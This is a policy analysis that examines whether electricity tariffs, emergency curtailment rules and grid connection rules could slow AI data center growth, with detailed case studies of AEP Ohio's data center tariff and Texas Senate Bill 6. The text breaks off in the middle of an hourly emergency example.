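# Electricity tariffs, curtailment rules and grid connection rules as ways to slow AI growth

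## How data centers get electricity, and why some people want to use it to slow AI

AI models run in data centers, which are warehouses of computer servers that draw power day and night. Their demand for power has grown quickly. Exelon, a company that owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, used to receive requests for about 50 megawatts (MW) from a typical site and now often receives requests for 1,000 MW or more, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. A thousand megawatts make one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Before a site can draw that much power, a utility has to connect it, a state regulator has to approve the terms, and the regional grid operator has to be satisfied that the lines can carry the load.

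Three main kinds of rules govern how data centers get electricity. Electricity tariffs set the published rates and contract terms that customers accept. Curtailment rules determine when a customer must cut its use of grid power. Connection rules determine who may join the grid, in what order and on what conditions. Regulators wrote nearly all of these rules to protect other customers from higher bills and to prevent blackouts, and several help data centers connect sooner. Some people who worry about the speed of AI development have asked whether the same rules could be used for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability or deployment, for example to give safety work more time.

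### How much power data centers use

US data centers had about 64.4 GW of grid power at the end of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), 25% more than a year earlier and nearly three times the 2020 figure. That count includes cryptocurrency mines, and other counts are much lower. Goldman Sachs, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI boom could make data centers consume 20% of US electricity*, put 2025 demand at 31 GW. Data centers use 4% to 5% of all US generation, according to *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026), a release from the nonprofit energy research institute EPRI. In Virginia, the state with the most data centers, the share is about a quarter.

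EPRI expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. The range is wide almost entirely because it is unclear how many planned projects will open. The low case counts most of the sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high case counts all the sites in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning.

Forecasts of data center capacity keep rising. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), published in July, gives 118 GW of installed capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The 2030 figure is 52% above BloombergNEF's forecast from seven months earlier. In June 2025, S&P Global expected 58 GW by the end of that year, and in September it raised the estimate to 61.8 GW (S&P Global, 2025). Both estimates were too low. So far, the grid has not kept data center growth below what forecasters expected.

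### One data center, from request to power

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for an AI data center in Virginia. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (McHale and Wiseman, 2026) assumes that AI training runs at 80% of maximum power on average. At that rate, the data center would use as much electricity in a year as about 330,000 average households. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, would probably both own the wires and supply the power. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, runs the transmission system and the wholesale market there.

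The developer begins by telling Dominion where the site is, how many megawatts it needs, at what voltage and by when. According to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the clean energy nonprofit RMI, customers below about 20 MW connect to local distribution wires, and larger ones connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system. Developers don't yet know how long the connection will take or what it will cost, so many file several applications for a single facility, as *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) describes.

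Dominion, which owns the transmission lines in this case, then leads three studies, each more detailed than the last, and PJM coordinates them. The feasibility study gives a rough cost and date. In the system impact study, engineers add the 500 MW to a computer model of the grid, simulate hard conditions such as a summer or winter peak, and look for equipment that would fail reliability standards. The results determine which lines and substations need work. The facilities study produces construction drawings for that work and firmer prices. The studies take 3 to 24 months depending on the utility, according to slides from ESIG, an association of grid engineers.

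None of the three studies tests whether the region has enough power plants. RMI notes that markets and long-term utility planning handle that question separately, so a data center can pass every study in a region that is short of power plants. PJM is such a region. Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* (2026), a release from an energy consultancy, reports 78 GW of committed data center load there and 36 GW of generating capacity in the pipeline.

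PJM also has to decide how much of the 500 MW to include in its forecast of future demand, which influences how much capacity the region buys. The utility submits an estimate, discounted for the chance that the project is cancelled, opens late or uses less than it asked for, and PJM checks for duplicates. Even after these discounts, PJM's forecast adds 39 GW of large loads by 2030 and 87 GW by 2040 to a system whose peak is 154 GW, according to *Speed to Power*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study (Kahrl and Frick, 2026).

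If the developer still wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement, which sets the technical requirements and who builds and pays for what, and often posts a large financial guarantee. It also needs a contract for the electricity itself. State utility commissions typically approve these contracts either through a standing tariff or by reviewing the individual deal (New Mexico Public Regulation Commission, *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey*, 2026). State regulators approved 29 standing tariffs for large loads in 2025, compared with 14 over the previous seven years, according to Lindemann and Haynes's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). Dominion has a tariff for customers of 25 MW and above whose average use is at least 75% of their maximum, and the 500 MW site would qualify.

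Construction is usually the longest stage of connecting to the grid. American Transmission Company, a transmission owner in the upper Midwest, tells customers to expect 6 to 18 months of planning and study, then at least 18 months and possibly 60 if the connection requires a line extension. Thomas and Matevosyan put the time to develop a new data center at two to three years, so a data center can be ready well before its grid connection.

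The developer typically pays for the equipment that links its site to the nearest substation. Upgrades deeper in the network count as benefiting everyone, so all customers generally share the cost. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, approves the method that assigns each utility its share. The state commission then decides how much of that share households pay and how much industry pays. Much of the political anger about data centers is about the state commission's decision.

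After testing, the site is energized and may start to draw power. By default it receives firm service, meaning the utility has built or bought enough capacity to supply it at all hours. Where a utility offers non-firm service, a developer in a hurry may prefer it, because the site can connect before the upgrades are finished if it accepts cuts in its power supply when the grid is strained. Non-firm service can end once the new lines are ready, or it can be permanent.

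A data center's monthly electricity bill has two large parts, a demand charge based on the highest rate at which it draws power and an energy charge based on the total it consumes. Under El Paso Electric's tariff for data centers above 50 MW, which Kahrl and Frick reproduce, the demand charge outside summer is $10.53 per kilowatt, so a 500 MW site would owe about $5.3 million a month for demand. If it ran at full power for 30 days, it would owe a little under $1 million for energy, with fuel normally billed separately. In summer peak hours the energy price rises from about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour to 15 cents, which gives data centers a strong reason to run less on hot afternoons. Some tariffs also set a minimum charge. A public utility district in Grant County, Washington, bills cryptocurrency miners each month for at least 75% of their highest demand in the previous year, even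 if their machines are idle.

In an emergency supply shortage, the grid operator first calls on customers who have agreed to cut back. If that fails, it orders utilities to disconnect some customers to prevent a wider blackout, which is called load shedding. A site with firm service keeps its power until late in that sequence. Non-firm customers lose theirs much earlier, and some contracts let the utility disconnect them remotely. Idaho Power can do this to one class of computing customers for up to 225 hours a year, or about 2.6% of the time. Federal reliability rules had not caught up with data centers by the middle of 2026. Thomas and Matevosyan point out that eleven mandatory standards applied to some wind and solar plants of about 20 MW, but none applied to a data center fifty times that size.

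### Far more requests than data centers

Filing a request to connect to the grid has been cheap, so the interconnection queues (lists of projects waiting for study or approval) have filled up. In September 2026, Reuters' *Texas' halt on powering data centers reflects US reckoning over 'ghost' demand* added up requests of more than 700 GW from very large customers across parts of the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South. That is over ten times the estimated current use by data centers nationwide, and Texas alone accounted for more than 474 GW. Wood Mackenzie's national count, reported by TechRadar, was 1,066 GW. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of that, which would still be some 300 GW, about 50% more than BloombergNEF expects to be running in 2035.

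Estimates of data center demand fall when utilities require developers to commit money. After Exelon began to require contracts that bind developers to credit obligations and to payments if they fall short of promised revenue, its tally of high-probability data center demand dropped from 18 GW to about 11 GW within two quarters. Reuters found that developers had proposed more than 100 data centers in Pennsylvania but had applied for the necessary permits for 20. Inexperience may further reduce the number that get built. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest announced US projects belong to companies that have never built a data center.

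A rule that halves the queue for grid connections may not have stopped any data center that would otherwise have opened. It may even help the serious projects, because engineers no longer spend months studying ones that will never be built. The remaining demand is still enough to strain the grid, and a PJM spokesman told Reuters that new generation was not keeping pace with it.

### What regulators may and may not do

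Two old principles limit what a utility or a commission can do to an unwanted customer. The first is the duty to serve. In most states a utility holds a monopoly over its territory, and in return it must supply any customer there who pays and meets its published terms. Dominion can therefore make the developer of the 500 MW site wait until the lines are ready, but it can't turn the developer away because it disapproves of what the servers will compute. Legislatures can loosen this arrangement, as Utah did in 2025. A customer of 100 MW or more there may now look for its own supply if the main utility finds that it can't serve the customer without major upgrades and costs.

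The second principle is that rates must be "just and reasonable" and must not discriminate unduly between customers. The Federal Power Act requires this of FERC, and most state legislatures require something similar of their commissions. In practice, the principle ties prices to the cost of service. McHale and Wiseman explain that regulators may treat one class of customers differently when that class causes different costs. Some data center companies object to separate treatment, arguing that the infrastructure they help pay for will benefit everybody. McHale and Wiseman reply that the new loads are so large that wider benefits are far from certain.

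A utility commission can justify a high minimum charge by pointing to the substation it pays for. It would have a much harder time justifying a surcharge meant to slow AI, because the dangers of AI are not a cost of supplying electricity. A legislature could write that purpose into law, but a commission probably could not adopt it under its present statute.

Authority over electricity is also split between federal and state regulators. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while the states regulate retail sales, power plants and local wires. Most of Texas has its own grid, run by an operator called ERCOT, whose connection rules FERC does not regulate. Connecting a large customer to a transmission line does not fit clearly under either federal or state authority. FERC long ago wrote standard procedures for connecting power plants, but Thomas and Matevosyan describe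 authority over large-load connections as unclear, with many utilities relying on improvised processes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026), FERC opened proceedings on six grid operators in June 2026 under a provision that lets it find a tariff unjust and unreasonable and order a new one. Federal rules may therefore conflict with a state's efforts to hold data centers back.

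### The case for slowing AI through the grid

People who want to use electricity to slow AI reason that AI chips need data centers and data centers need power, so the power supply limits compute, the computing capacity available to train and run models. Developers with less compute train fewer or smaller models and serve fewer users. Whoever controls the power supply therefore has some control over the pace of AI.

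There is decent evidence that power limits data center growth. BloombergNEF estimates that expected AI chip sales would require the United States to add 207 GW of data center capacity between 2023 and 2033, but it forecasts 63 GW less because of energy constraints. On this estimate, power is already a tighter limit than chips. BloombergNEF also lists ways the gap could close, and two of them would leave AI growth largely intact. Owners could replace old chips sooner with more efficient ones, or install more chips abroad. Developers could also generate their own power. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. At that rate, meeting its forecast would take 48 GW of gas plants at data center sites by 2035. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (November 2026) reports that developers are already planning such plants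 because getting power early is so profitable.

The last link, from compute to AI progress, needs separate consideration because better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. Later sections examine each link and estimate how much AI would slow.

The most direct way to slow frontier AI would be an international halt, which would need at least the United States and China to agree and to be able to check on each other. Some people look to electricity regulation partly because they doubt that this can happen, or can happen in time. Utility commissions already have staff, legal powers and regular proceedings, and they can act without a treaty. A 500 MW site is also hard to hide and takes years to connect, which leaves time to intervene. The obvious objection is that restrictions in one country leave other countries free to continue, and companies can move. A few advocates would go further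 than the existing rules and make grid access depend on AI safety conditions.

The levers themselves are of three kinds.

| Lever | What it changes for a 500 MW site | Who holds it | Main cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Rates, minimum charges, deposits, length of contract | State commissions; FERC for transmission charges | Ohio |
| Interruption | When the site must cut its use, and for how long | Grid operators and utilities, under state or FERC rules | Texas Senate Bill 6; PJM's rejected plan |
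| Access | Whether the site may connect, when and on what conditions | Utilities and grid operators; governors and legislatures when they intervene | The Texas freeze; Ireland, Singapore and Quebec |

Tariffs, curtailment rules and connection rules are unlikely to slow AI growth equally. The New Mexico commission calls data centers "relatively price-insensitive", and companies that will build a private gas plant to open sooner are willing to pay a lot to save time. That suggests a higher bill would slow them less than a longer wait. It also helps explain why Kahrl and Frick list large-load tariffs among the ways to speed up connections. A tariff that settles in advance who bears the risk can spare a developer a long dispute before the commission.

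## Ohio: a tariff that makes data centers pay for the power they reserve

AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of the multistate utility company American Electric Power (AEP), runs the power lines in much of Ohio, including the area around Columbus, where technology companies have built many data centers. Under Ohio law it owns no power plants, and its customers can choose who sells them electricity. In 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio. In 2025 state regulators told it to start again, on terms that make a new data center pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if that capacity goes unused. Ohio is a useful case for studying how a price rule affects data center growth because AEP Ohio counted the projects before and after.

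### From a halt to a tariff

AEP Ohio (2025) told developers in a letter that the transmission lines bringing power into central Ohio had reached their limit, so it had stopped signing data center contracts there and queued developers in the order they had contacted it. E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* reports that by the summer of 2025 the queue held 50 customers asking for 30 GW. The combined peak demand of all AEP's Ohio customers has been between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years.

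In May 2024 AEP Ohio asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) to approve special terms for data centers. According to S&P Global, data centers would pay for at least 90% of their reserved capacity, or 95% for mobile ones, such as cryptocurrency miners in movable structures. Contracts would run at least ten years, and AEP Ohio would decide how much collateral each customer had to post.

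Two rival settlements followed in October 2024. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the Data Center Coalition and an Ohio manufacturers' group signed one. AEP Ohio signed the other with the commission's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (the state's advocate for residential customers), Walmart and a group that represents low-income households. The commission adopted AEP Ohio's version on July 9, 2025, with a small change to the collateral rules.

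Rates must not discriminate unduly, so the commission needed a reason to single out data centers. According to a passage of the order that EPRI quotes, the commissioners were persuaded that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers don't. If demand for AI fell, many data centers might shrink or close at once, and other customers would have to pay for the lines built for the data centers.

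Slowing AI was not a goal of the case. In the commission's announcement (PUCO, 2025), its chair, Jenifer French, promised a "dependable and reasonable environment for data centers to continue to thrive". The commission also ordered AEP Ohio to lift its halt on new contracts in central Ohio as soon as possible. Because the halt had blocked all new contracts there, the tariff loosened the restriction on growth.

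News From The States reported that the commission later set aside an appeal by the technology companies and the manufacturers. The dispute then went to the Ohio Supreme Court, where the Ohio Consumers' Counsel filed a brief in March 2026 defending the tariff (Scioto Post, *Battle at the Supreme Court*, 2026).

### What a developer signs

The tariff took effect on July 23, 2025. The table below applies its main terms to a site that reserves 1,000 MW. The terms come from the tariff book in force in late August (AEP Ohio, 2026) and the company's summary, AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*. The dollar figures assume that the transmission charge stays at the tariff book's $6.74 per kilowatt per month for the whole contract.

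| Term | Rule | For a 1,000 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | New data centers above 25 MW, counting sites with the same owner together | Covered |
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000, depending on size | $100,000 |
| Contract length | A ramp of up to 4 years, then 8 more years | Up to 12 years |
| Ramp | At least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of final capacity in years 1 to 4 | 500, 650, 800 and 900 MW |
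| Minimum billing demand | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 850 MW after the ramp |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract | About $375 million |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges | About $207 million |

Only sites that reserve more than roughly 117 MW must pay for the full 85%. A site that reserves just over 25 MW must pay for about 60% of its reserved power, and a 50 MW site for about 73%. The tariff adds up all of one owner's new sites, so a company can't avoid these minimums by splitting a large campus into small ones.

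Data centers that signed before the tariff took effect kept easier terms. They must pay for at least 60% of the capacity they reserve, although the law firm Vorys puts the figure at 65%. If one of them expands by more than 25 MW, the new rules apply to the expansion.

A customer with a four-year ramp can't use the exit fee to leave until the end of year nine, and the fee is three more years of minimum charges. It therefore pays the minimum for all twelve years of the contract whether it stays or leaves. The main relief is that AEP Ohio may transfer up to 25% of the customer's capacity to another data center that agrees to take it. The two customers may not pay each other for the transfer, which keeps developers from reserving capacity to resell it.

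A developer that signs a contract but never opens its data center owes charges on its full reserved capacity, without the 15% discount, for every month of the initial term, unless it reaches some other agreement with AEP Ohio. For 1,000 MW, this is about $970 million over twelve years. A separate letter of agreement requires the developer to repay the cost of building its local connection if it cancels or delays by more than a year.

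The collateral requirement affects some companies much more than others. A customer is exempt if it has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds more than ten times the required collateral in cash, or about $3.75 billion for the 1,000 MW site. The largest technology companies easily meet both conditions. A property developer that has no tenant yet, or a young company that rents out AI chips, usually doesn't, and has to provide a guarantor, a bank letter of credit or $375 million in cash within 30 days of signing.

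The tariff also bars new data centers from AEP Ohio's pilot programs that bill some customers for transmission according to how much power they draw when the regional grid peaks. In one program, a customer that shut down for the single peak hour of the year could owe almost nothing for transmission. The ban protects other customers, who would otherwise pay the difference, but it also removes a reason for new data centers to use less power when the grid is most strained.

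### The bill for a site that uses less than it reserved

Suppose the company has finished its ramp but needs only 300 MW of the 1,000 MW it reserved, perhaps because it could not get enough chips. The site connects at transmission voltage and draws a steady 300 MW, which is 219 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an average month. AEP Ohio bills the company for transmission as if the site had drawn 850 MW.

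The company buys the power itself from a supplier it chooses. The calculation below substitutes AEP Ohio's posted default price for that supplier's price. For customers at this voltage, the default price is 7.17 cents per kWh for energy and 1.579 cents for capacity. The calculation leaves out taxes and minor charges.

| Monthly charge | Billed on actual use (300 MW) | Billed under the tariff (850 MW) |
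|---|---|---|
| Transmission, at $6.74 per kW | $2.0 million | $5.7 million |
| Power supply, at 8.749 cents per kWh | $19.2 million | $19.2 million |
| Fixed and small usage charges | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Total | $21.3 million | $25.0 million |
| Average per kWh | 9.7 cents | 11.4 cents |

The minimum adds about $3.7 million a month, or 17%. It doesn't add more because Ohio's 85% rule covers only the wires. The company pays AEP Ohio for 550 MW of transmission that it doesn't use, but it buys no electricity for the idle capacity unless its supply contract has its own minimum.

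The commission has tightened the terms twice since. In April 2026 it approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, as WVXU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026) reported. The tariff book lists a supplement of $20,000 a month for new sites at transmission voltage, which is 0.08% of a $25 million bill. Under the second change, made in August, a data center that wants its power supplied through default service must give 180 days' notice. PUCO (2026) requires AEP Ohio to buy that customer's power separately and charge it the full cost, so other customers on the default rate no longer share that cost.

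### Where the 30 GW went

When AEP Ohio reopened the queue, developers had 45 days to pay a fee of at most $100,000 per study and name a site they controlled. By the September 2025 deadline, they had requested studies of 36 sites totaling about 13 GW, and about 17 GW had dropped out. A developer that won't spend $100,000 on a project worth billions probably has no firm plan to build it. But developers had already seen the tariff, and some may have left because of the commitments it would require later.

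For the studies, AEP's engineers simulated the failure of each line and transformer, and then of two in sequence. They found that the grid couldn't reliably serve any of the 13 GW until a new 765-kilovolt line from Indiana, or an equivalent, was ready around the end of 2031. The last sites in the central Ohio queue, totaling 4.4 GW, also needed another regional project, and AEP Ohio gave them a planning date of 2033. Each developer then had 60 days to sign its contracts or lose its place.

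On February 12, 2026, AEP Ohio told the commission that developers had signed for 5,642 MW under the tariff. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that the company projected service by 2030, earlier than the dates in its November letter. Developers had signed for another 12,219 MW before the tariff, for a total of 17,861 MW. About two-thirds of AEP Ohio's contracted data center load is therefore on the older, easier terms.

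AEP Ohio credits the tariff with the fall. In a press release quoted in Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the company wrote that uncertain projects did not sign, "effectively filtering them out". The company's critics, including the manufacturers' group, think that most of the 30 GW was never real, so its disappearance is weak evidence of the tariff's effect. Their view gained some support in March 2026. Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) reports that commission staff reviewing a separate AEP Ohio rate found that the company had overstated load growth and counted some data center demand more than once, and that AEP accepted the corrected numbers.

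The two accounts differ about who deserves credit, but under either one, most of the capacity that vanished would not have been built. That leaves the 7.4 GW whose developers paid for a study and then declined to sign. Some of those projects were probably serious. Developers signed for about half of the studied capacity in central Ohio but only a quarter elsewhere in AEP Ohio's territory, where the connection date was earlier, so a long wait can't explain the whole drop. Cost can't easily explain it either, at least for a well-funded company, because the minimum charges on 1,000 MW come to about $750 million over twelve years, which is small next to the price of the chips. My best guess is that weakly financed developers left because of the collateral and some strong ones left to find power sooner in another state.

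The latest figures show the pipeline growing. Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, reported that AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose 22% in one quarter to 84 GW, mainly because of a single 10.4 GW data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. That site is nearly twice the size of everything developers signed for in the first round, though it is unclear whether SB Energy signed on the tariff's terms. Contracted capacity also far exceeds current use. Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a brief from a free-market think tank, puts Ohio's data center demand at roughly 600 MW today and at up to 3.7 GW in 2030.

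### Electricity next to the cost of the chips

A tariff can slow AI only if the price of electricity affects the decision to build. A 1 GW site running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. That electricity costs $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion at 7 to 9 cents per kWh, or about $0.85 billion at the Ohio rates used above.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a 1 GW AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The Stargate project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, announced as $500 billion for 10 GW, works out to $50 billion per GW. If the owner spreads $50 billion evenly over five years, a rough guess at how long the chips stay competitive, the site costs $10 billion a year before electricity. Electricity adds $0.8 billion a year, about 7% of the $10.8 billion total. Including interest on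 the $50 billion would lower that share, and spreading the cost of the buildings over a longer life would raise it somewhat.

From there it is possible to work out how far rates would have to rise.

| Increase in the site's total yearly cost | Electricity bill needed | Price per kWh | Multiple of today's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.8 billion | 9 cents | 1 |
| 10% | $1.9 billion | 21 cents | 2.4 |
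| 50% | $6.2 billion | 71 cents | 7.8 |

The price increase needed to stop a project depends on its expected profit. A company that expects a profit of 10% of its costs would drop a site if power cost a little over twice as much. One that expects 50% would keep building until power cost nearly eight times as much. These results don't depend much on the $50 billion site cost. If a site cost $30 billion, the price of electricity would still have to rise by about 85% to add 10% to the total.

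AEP Ohio's tariff is far below those levels. The minimum adds nothing for a site that uses everything it reserves. The commission also controls only part of the bill, since the market sets the supply price. To add 10% to the cost of a 1 GW site through the transmission charge alone, the commission would have to raise that charge from $6.74 per kilowatt to about $97, roughly fourteen times as much. No commission could defend that as the cost of service, and the data center company would move to another state or build its own power plant long before the charge got that high.

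Delays cost these companies far more. If $50 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $830 million each month, so leaving finished servers without power for a month costs the owner roughly as much as a year of electricity. They will therefore accept almost any tariff that gets them connected sooner.

### How the model spread

Many other states have adopted terms like Ohio's. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, reviewed 55 large-load tariffs in 2026, according to Utility Dive. They used a tracker run by the data company Halcyon, which had logged 264 filings for data centers, factories and other large customers by August 17. That count includes proposals, and regulators have approved far fewer standing tariffs.

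The researchers identified 18 elements that utilities use to control their risk. Eight have appeared in more than two-thirds of tariffs since before 2025, including minimum contract lengths, minimum billing demand and collateral. Five more are becoming common, including upfront payment for studies, a fixed time to ramp up, and exit fees. Ohio's tariff has all of these. Another of the five is a "hold harmless" clause, which requires the customer to cover any difference between what it has paid and the cost of serving it.

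Contracts are also getting longer. Tariffs proposed before 2025 had an average minimum term of five years, and those proposed later average twelve, the same as Ohio's with its longest ramp. Terms still vary widely, with a five-year minimum at Entergy Louisiana and a twenty-year minimum proposed by El Paso Electric. The minimum customer size covered by the tariffs ranges from less than 1 MW to 150 MW.

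Other states have pursued similar terms in different ways. Oregon's legislature passed the POWER Act in 2025, which requires the state commission to put users above 20 MW in their own class, with contracts of at least ten years. Pennsylvania's commission proposed a voluntary model tariff for utilities in November 2025. In Virginia, Dominion asked for a 14-year minimum term. Dominion owns power plants as well as wires, and the terms that Virginia's commission approved require customers to pay for at least 85% of the wires capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity. The generating minimum would cost the site that reserved 1,000 MW and used 300 MW much more than any of Ohio's terms.

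The Buckeye Institute warns that AEP's tariff risks driving data centers to other states, but that risk shrinks as other states ask for twelve-year contracts too. The spread of these tariffs also makes them harder to avoid by moving, though this does little to slow AI because the tariffs themselves hardly slow it.

### Whether the tariffs protect other customers

The tariffs should be judged mainly on whether they keep the cost of data centers off other people's bills, as regulators intended. Utilities and technology companies often argue that large customers lower those bills by helping to pay for the existing grid. Whether this is true depends on how much new equipment those customers need.

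For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year and 5,000 MW of demand has to recover $200 a year per kilowatt. If a new 1,000 MW data center needs $100 million a year of new equipment, the cost per kilowatt falls to $183. If it needs $300 million, the cost rises to $217. If the utility spends the $100 million and the data center then leaves, the remaining customers pay $220. A minimum charge deals with the last case but not the second, where the data center stays and the rates themselves are too low.

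American Electric Power (AEP) estimates in *AEP Reports Third-Quarter 2026 Earnings, Expands Capital Plan and Increases Growth Outlook* (2026) that signed contracts will cover up to $21 billion of fixed costs that residential customers would otherwise pay, and it cites a second proposed rate cut in Indiana. The estimate leaves out Ohio because it covers only the states where AEP owns power plants as well as wires. *Tailored for Scale* (2025), a study by the consultancy E3 that Amazon paid for, similarly found that Amazon's data centers paid the utilities in the study more than they cost to serve. AEP and Amazon both have a stake in the answer, and both findings depend on the future cost of equipment, which has been rising.

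The two sides in Ohio disagree about which way the tariff shifts costs. *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), from the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, argues that the technology companies' settlement would have shifted more costs onto households. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association believes the reverse. Its *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) complains that the commission produced no analysis showing that the minimums were needed, and cites the group's own expert witness, who testified that they could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". It also points out that AEP told investors that the contractual minimums were raising its revenue. But AEP's revenue can rise while household bills fall, if the extra money comes from data centers. The group's complaint about inflated forecasts is stronger, because the region uses the forecasts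 to plan lines and buy capacity, and all customers share that cost if the demand never arrives. Signed contracts backed by collateral should improve the forecasts, and AEP Ohio now gives PJM the smaller figure.

The length of the contracts is a more serious weakness. Utilities usually recover the cost of a power plant over 20 to 30 years. If a utility builds one for a data center and recovers the cost in equal yearly amounts, a twelve-year contract leaves 40% of a 20-year plant unpaid when it ends, and 60% of a 30-year one. If the data center then leaves, someone else has to pay the rest. Most probably won't leave, since a site with a working 1,000 MW connection is valuable, and another company would probably take it over. But the commission treated data centers differently because they might all get into trouble together, and in that case there would be no one to take over the sites. El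 Paso Electric's proposed 20-year term is closer to the life of the equipment.

AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, so its customers avoid that risk, but they still face the risk of higher market prices. Data centers there buy power from the same regional market as everyone else, so when demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for households too. According to AEP Ohio's November letter, its engineers assumed there would be enough power plants and did not study how 13 GW of new demand would affect wholesale prices. The August 2026 order keeps the direct cost of supplying data centers out of the default rate, but it can't keep out the higher market price, because PJM runs that market and FERC regulates it.

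## Texas Senate Bill 6: a duty to cut power use in an emergency

Ohio's tariff changes what a data center pays for power, and a company with enough money can pay it and carry on. Texas legislators went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which lets ERCOT order utilities to take large new customers off the grid in an emergency, whatever those customers are willing to pay.

The sponsors were worried about blackouts, and slowing AI was not among the law's aims. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), ERCOT expected 130 to 150 GW of new demand by 2030 on a system that peaked at 86 GW in 2024. The sponsors called this growth an opportunity that the state had to manage. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas to write connection standards that "support business development" while keeping the system reliable and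 avoiding wasted infrastructure.

The duty to cut power use applies to large data centers that a utility's usual emergency outages could miss. In a severe shortage, utilities shed load by switching off local distribution circuits, in rotation if they can. A large data center draws from the transmission system instead, so without special switching equipment it could keep running while the neighborhoods around it lost power.

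### Who must cut, and when

SB 6 provides for three mandatory cuts and a paid, voluntary one, and they cover different sites.

| Type of cut | Sites covered | When ERCOT may call for it | Notice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run backup generators or reduce use | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup for at least half their demand | After it has used its available market services | "Reasonable notice" | None specified |
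| Load shedding | Sites connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | When it orders utilities to shed load | Utility confers with the customer where feasible | None specified |
| Cut beside an existing power plant | New sites above 75 MW that share a meter with a plant registered as stand-alone on September 1, 2025 | In an actual or expected emergency | 30 minutes to comply | None |
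| Paid reduction | Volunteers of 75 MW or more | Before an expected emergency | At least 24 hours | Competitive price |

Under the backup rule, a new site must tell its utility about any backup generators that can't export power to the grid and can together serve at least half of its demand. ERCOT sets a threshold, before or during an emergency, at which it may warn these customers that an order could follow. It may give the order only after it has deployed every available market service except the reserves that steady the grid's frequency. A customer that receives the order chooses whether to start its generators or reduce its use, either of which relieves the grid.

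As the law is worded, this rule does not apply to a site whose generators cover only 40% of its demand, so the site may keep drawing full power until load shedding begins.

The load-shedding rule applies to all non-critical customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025, with no 75 MW threshold, according to *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow. Before a customer connects, the utility must install any equipment needed to shed the customer's load. This part of the law doesn't cover data centers that connected in 2025 or earlier, however large they are.

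The paid service is closer to an ordinary contract. ERCOT must buy demand reductions competitively, and a participant must stay off until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely bring it back. Utility Dive reported that participants could either cut their power use or switch to backup generation. Customers that already cut back when wholesale prices rise can't join, so ERCOT doesn't pay for reductions it would have got for free.

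### Which rules are final

The commission has adopted standard conditions for data centers beside existing power plants. On September 18, 2026, it also adopted the general connection standards. The March draft of those standards was stricter. According to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026), it included a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and a security deposit of the same size, most of which a developer would lose if it gave up or shrank the project. A 500 MW site would have paid a $25 million fee, about 0.1% of the roughly $25 billion such a site costs to build and equip. The industry still objected. According to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026), the commission dropped the fee and gave developers longer to meet their deadlines for drawing power.

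Two other parts of the rules, the paid reduction service and a review of transmission charges, were unfinished when the law firm Lloyd Gosselink surveyed the rulemakings in *Now What?*, before the 2026 votes. Transmission charges in Texas depend on a customer's demand during four summer peaks, one in each month from June to September. As under AEP Ohio's pilot programs, a customer that shuts down for the peaks can avoid most of the charge. Lloyd Gosselink found little agreement on what should replace this method.

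### One emergency, hour by hour

In this example, a winter shortage affects two 500 MW data centers that connected in 2026. One has backup generators for its full load, and the other has none. Neither joined the paid service. ERCOT declares three levels of emergency as its reserves fall, and it may order load shedding at the third. The times below are invented, but the sequence follows the law.

| Time | ERCOT | Site with full backup | Site without backup |
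|---|---|---|---|
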